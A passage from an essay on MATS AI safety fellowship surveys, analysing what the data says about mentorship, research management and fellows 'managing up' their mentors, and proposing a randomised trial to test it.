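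Fellows can limit the risk by working in sprints. Nanda recommends that people starting their first full projects work for one or two weeks at a time, then review what they learned and switch projects unless the current one looks truly promising. That default is too harsh for a fellow a month from finishing a paper, but that fellow can still set a date every two weeks to decide whether to continue, and send the mentor the decision and the reasons.

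## What programme surveys show

Most of the advice so far comes from individual mentors and fellows describing what worked for them. MATS has also surveyed whole cohorts. The closest thing it measured to managing up is research management, because research managers help fellows prepare for meetings and tell mentors how projects are going.

The most detailed figures are from 2023 and 2024, when research management was new, so they may not match what fellows would find today.

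### Ratings of mentors

At the end of the winter 2023-24 MATS programme, fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme according to 38% of them, and half of the others said their peers were. The summer before, the average rating was 8.0, and Rocket and colleagues found that 61% of fellows credited their mentor with at least half the programme's value.

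Individual answers varied much more than these averages suggest. One fellow in summer 2023 put the mentor's share of the value above 90%, mainly for conversations in which the mentor noticed slight misconceptions. Another put it at 10%, for ideas and objections that the fellow wouldn't have come up with. Many fellows rated their mentor highly but gave them a small share because they had got so much from peers and other researchers in Berkeley.

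Fellows who had stopped seeing their publication record as a career obstacle by the end of that summer tended to give their mentors more of the credit. This may be because their mentors helped them publish, because people remember their mentors more kindly when their projects go well, or both.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 72% called mentorship either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of the value, and 82% said this of their peers. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience.

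This last finding matters a lot for managing up because a fellow can't change either of those things once the programme has started. Choosing a mentor with enough time might help more than any skill at running meetings. But MATS gave no figures for how strong the pattern was, and the survey can't rule out that managing up helps most when the mentor has little time.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from MATS staff. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of fellow selection, warns that alumni chose whether to respond and that successful ones were more likely to. The counts still suggest that a mentor's reference matters.

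### How much research management helped

In winter 2023-24, MATS asked fellows and mentors to estimate how much more they had accomplished because of research management, how many productive hours they had gained from it over the 10 weeks, and how large a grant would have been worth as much to them. Of the 56 fellows who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The published totals imply that about 15 mentors answered.

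| Estimated benefit | Fellows: median | Fellows: mean | Mentors: median | Mentors: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount accomplished | +10% | +14% | +10% | +12% |
| Productive hours gained | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Grant of equal value | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

The means for hours and grants are far above the medians because a few people reported very large benefits. One fellow said a research manager had resolved major problems in the group and helped shape the fellow's career. Another, an experienced researcher working alone, didn't need help to stay on track and thought most of the meetings had been a poor use of time.

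Some mentors also reported that research management had modestly improved their meetings with fellows, and others reported a significant improvement. One mentor who estimated the improvement at 1% to 25% said fellows sometimes brought a sensible plan for the rest of the programme. Another in the same range thought they and their fellow would have settled on the same direction anyway, but more slowly. The mentor who switched from group to individual meetings chose 25% to 50%.

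The remark about plans is the closest these surveys come to describing managing up, since bringing a plan is a large part of it. But these fellows had a research manager helping them, and nobody knows what they would have brought on their own.

MATS then asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves if there had been no research managers. All of them thought they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they probably would not have given the time, 36% said they probably would have, and 7% said they almost certainly would have. Similarly, 55% of fellows the summer before thought their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if asked.

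About six of roughly 14 mentors surveyed leaned towards giving fellows more time, so a fellow who asks for more can expect a refusal slightly more often than not. Asking still seems worthwhile, although mentors may be less generous in a busy week than they were in the survey.

### Checking the estimates against each other

MATS called the questions about accomplishments and productive hours "functionally similar", but the fellows' answers don't match. In a 400-hour programme, 10 extra productive hours is a gain of 2.5%, while accomplishing 10% more through extra productive hours alone would take 40. The means don't match either. The average gain in productive hours was 21, or about 5% of the programme, while the average gain in accomplishments was 14%.

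One explanation is that research managers helped fellows use the same hours better, for example by talking them out of a two-week detour. Another is that fellows didn't count all 40 hours of a working week as productive. That can't explain the whole gap, because 10 hours is 10% of the total only if a fellow has about two productive hours a day. Many people may also have picked a round number for both questions.

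The mentors' medians are easier to reconcile. Four hours is 10% of 40 hours, and someone mentoring two or three fellows could plausibly spend 40 hours on it, at four hours a week for 10 weeks. This explanation holds only if mentors were thinking about what they accomplished as mentors, and the question wasn't worded that way.

The grant figures don't follow from the hours either. Fellows who reported gaining any hours valued the help at an average of $160 per hour gained, though their stipend was $30 an hour. Others reported no extra hours but still put a positive value on the help, so they must have been counting other benefits, such as emotional support or career advice.

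Of the two measures, hours saved is probably the more reliable. Fellows can remember particular occasions when a research manager saved them time, but to estimate a percentage they have to imagine the whole programme without one. The typical reported gain was an hour a week. It isn't clear whether fellows subtracted the time they spent in meetings with the research manager, which could easily be half an hour a week.

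The figures from summer 2023, when MATS offered confidential coaching instead, are strikingly similar. The median fellow who used it reported gaining 8 productive hours in 8 weeks, which is also an hour a week, and valued it at $750. Fellows' average likelihood of recommending the service was 7.9 out of 10 both times. (The mean grant value that summer was much higher, at $3,705, partly because one fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed that it wasn't a typo.)

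The switch to research management therefore seems to have made little difference to what a typical user gained, and the new benefit went to mentors. The comparison is rough, though, because the coaching was optional and the people who booked it presumably wanted help. Research management reached almost everyone, including fellows who wouldn't have asked for it, so it might be an improvement even though the average gain was equal.

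### When mentors step back

MATS concluded that research management helped fellows more in the spring 2024 extension than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less engaged and fellows had to be more independent. The extension ran from April to July with 36 fellows. MATS surveyed them at the end, when 16 replied, and again about five months later, when 18 did. Fellows said the benefits of research management included better interactions with their mentors, accountability and help with setting priorities.

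Some fellows didn't know how to use their research managers' help, especially junior fellows who had rarely worked with a manager. MATS thought its research managers should be more explicit about what they could offer. Advice on managing up has the same problem, because someone who has never run a project may not know which kinds of help to ask for. A research manager could make this easier by asking to see something specific, such as the page the fellow plans to bring to the next mentor meeting.

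Fellows who had finished the extension advised later ones to plan for their mentor's absence and to discuss beforehand how much support to expect. They also recommended seeking feedback early and regularly. MATS didn't compare fellows who had done these things with fellows who hadn't, so the advice rests on experience, much like the mentors' guides.

Some new fellows that spring were extending an earlier fellow's project but had not been introduced to that fellow. MATS thought an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. A fellow who asks their mentor in the first week whether anyone has worked on the same question might avoid this delay, and asking takes a minute of the mentor's time.

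### What mentors say fellows lack

In interviews about the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts, seven current and former MATS mentors described their most promising fellows and what the others lacked. Some felt that their limited meeting time would have been more productive if fellows had been better at briefly explaining what they had done and where they were stuck. They also wanted fellows to put the most important points first and lead the conversation more.

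The mentors said many fellows lost a lot of time trying to work everything out alone. The most promising ones got help from other fellows or from researchers elsewhere in Berkeley, which saved their mentors time too. Mentors also noticed that many fellows got discouraged when their first one or two research directions failed, while the best stayed curious without a clear direction.

The interviewer was surprised by how often social skills, motivation and mental health came up, even in answers to very open questions. In the interviewer's experience, junior people worried more about not being clever enough or not having a PhD. But the interviewer, who had studied clinical psychology, wondered whether they had unintentionally prompted these answers. Mentors also wanted technical skill and well-developed views about AI risk, so they didn't think good meetings were enough.

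A mentor in the winter 2023-24 survey was very happy with their fellows, but thought one or two were hidden talents who would be great researchers if poor communication, among other things, weren't holding them back.

The sample was small, at about eight mentors, and the interviewer didn't report how many of the seven raised each problem. Mentors can judge well whether a meeting wasted their time. It is harder for them to know whether a clearer explanation would have improved the research, because a fellow who can't explain a result clearly may not have understood it. A better agenda wouldn't fix that lack of understanding, although writing one might reveal it sooner.

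### Why none of this isolates managing up

Nearly all of these figures are people's own estimates of what helped them. MATS never ran part of a cohort without research managers for comparison. It also didn't record which fellows prepared documents or asked for help early, so it isn't possible to compare those habits with results.

Career outcomes have the same weakness. By late 2025, MATS reported that 80% of its alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, gives a preliminary figure of around 80% still in the field. But its author was still looking for collaborators to work out what would have happened without the fellowships. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. People selected from that pool might well have found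 jobs in AI safety anyway.

Ability could also explain any link between managing up and good results. A strong researcher finds it easier to choose the right question for a meeting, write a clear page about it and predict the mentor's answer, and would probably do good research even with mediocre meetings. If well-prepared fellows turned out to publish more, the preparation might have caused only some of the difference, or none.

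Mentors' ratings of fellows can't separate running meetings well from doing good research. MATS asks mentors to score fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores across four cohorts. The analysis calls this a halo effect, meaning that a good general impression raises every score. Another possible explanation is that fellows who are good at one thing are also good at the others. Either way, a mentor who enjoys a fellow's well-run meetings might give higher marks for research execution even if the research is no better.

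Applications don't predict these ratings well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts, using coding tests, education and, for the last two, reviewers' scores. The analysis included fewer than 70 fellows from each cohort, so the percentages are rough. MATS suggests that the mentor's fit with the fellow and the choice of project account for much of the rest. Managing up might also contribute, as might luck, differences in how strictly mentors mark, and abilities that don't show in an application.

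The supply of mentors may matter more than anything fellows do. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can mentor and supervise was holding back AI safety organisations. Managing up helps fellows make better use of their time with a mentor, but a fellow who gets an hour may still do better than one who manages half an hour perfectly.

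A randomised trial could settle some of this. MATS could invite a random half of a cohort to a two-hour workshop on preparing for mentor meetings, and hold the same workshop for the other half after the programme. With 60 fellows in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, enough to move an average fellow to about the 70th percentile. A workshop that short is unlikely to have that large an effect. Combining three cohorts of that size would lower the detectable effect to about 0.3 standard deviations.

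Fellows in the same stream would probably share what they had learned, which would make the workshop look less useful than it was. MATS could avoid this by assigning whole streams to one group or the other, but it would then need more fellows to detect the same effect. MATS would also need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the mentor's impression. Research plans are one option. MATS had alumni grade them in winter 2023-24, and the graders wouldn't need to know who had attended the workshop.

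Universities could run the same trial with more people, but the results would only partly apply to fellowships. A PhD student has years to learn how a supervisor works and can recover from a bad first term. A fellow has 12 weeks and needs the mentor's endorsement at the end. Training in how to explain a result on one page should help both equally. Training that takes a year to improve the relationship could be well worth it for the student but too slow to help the fellow.
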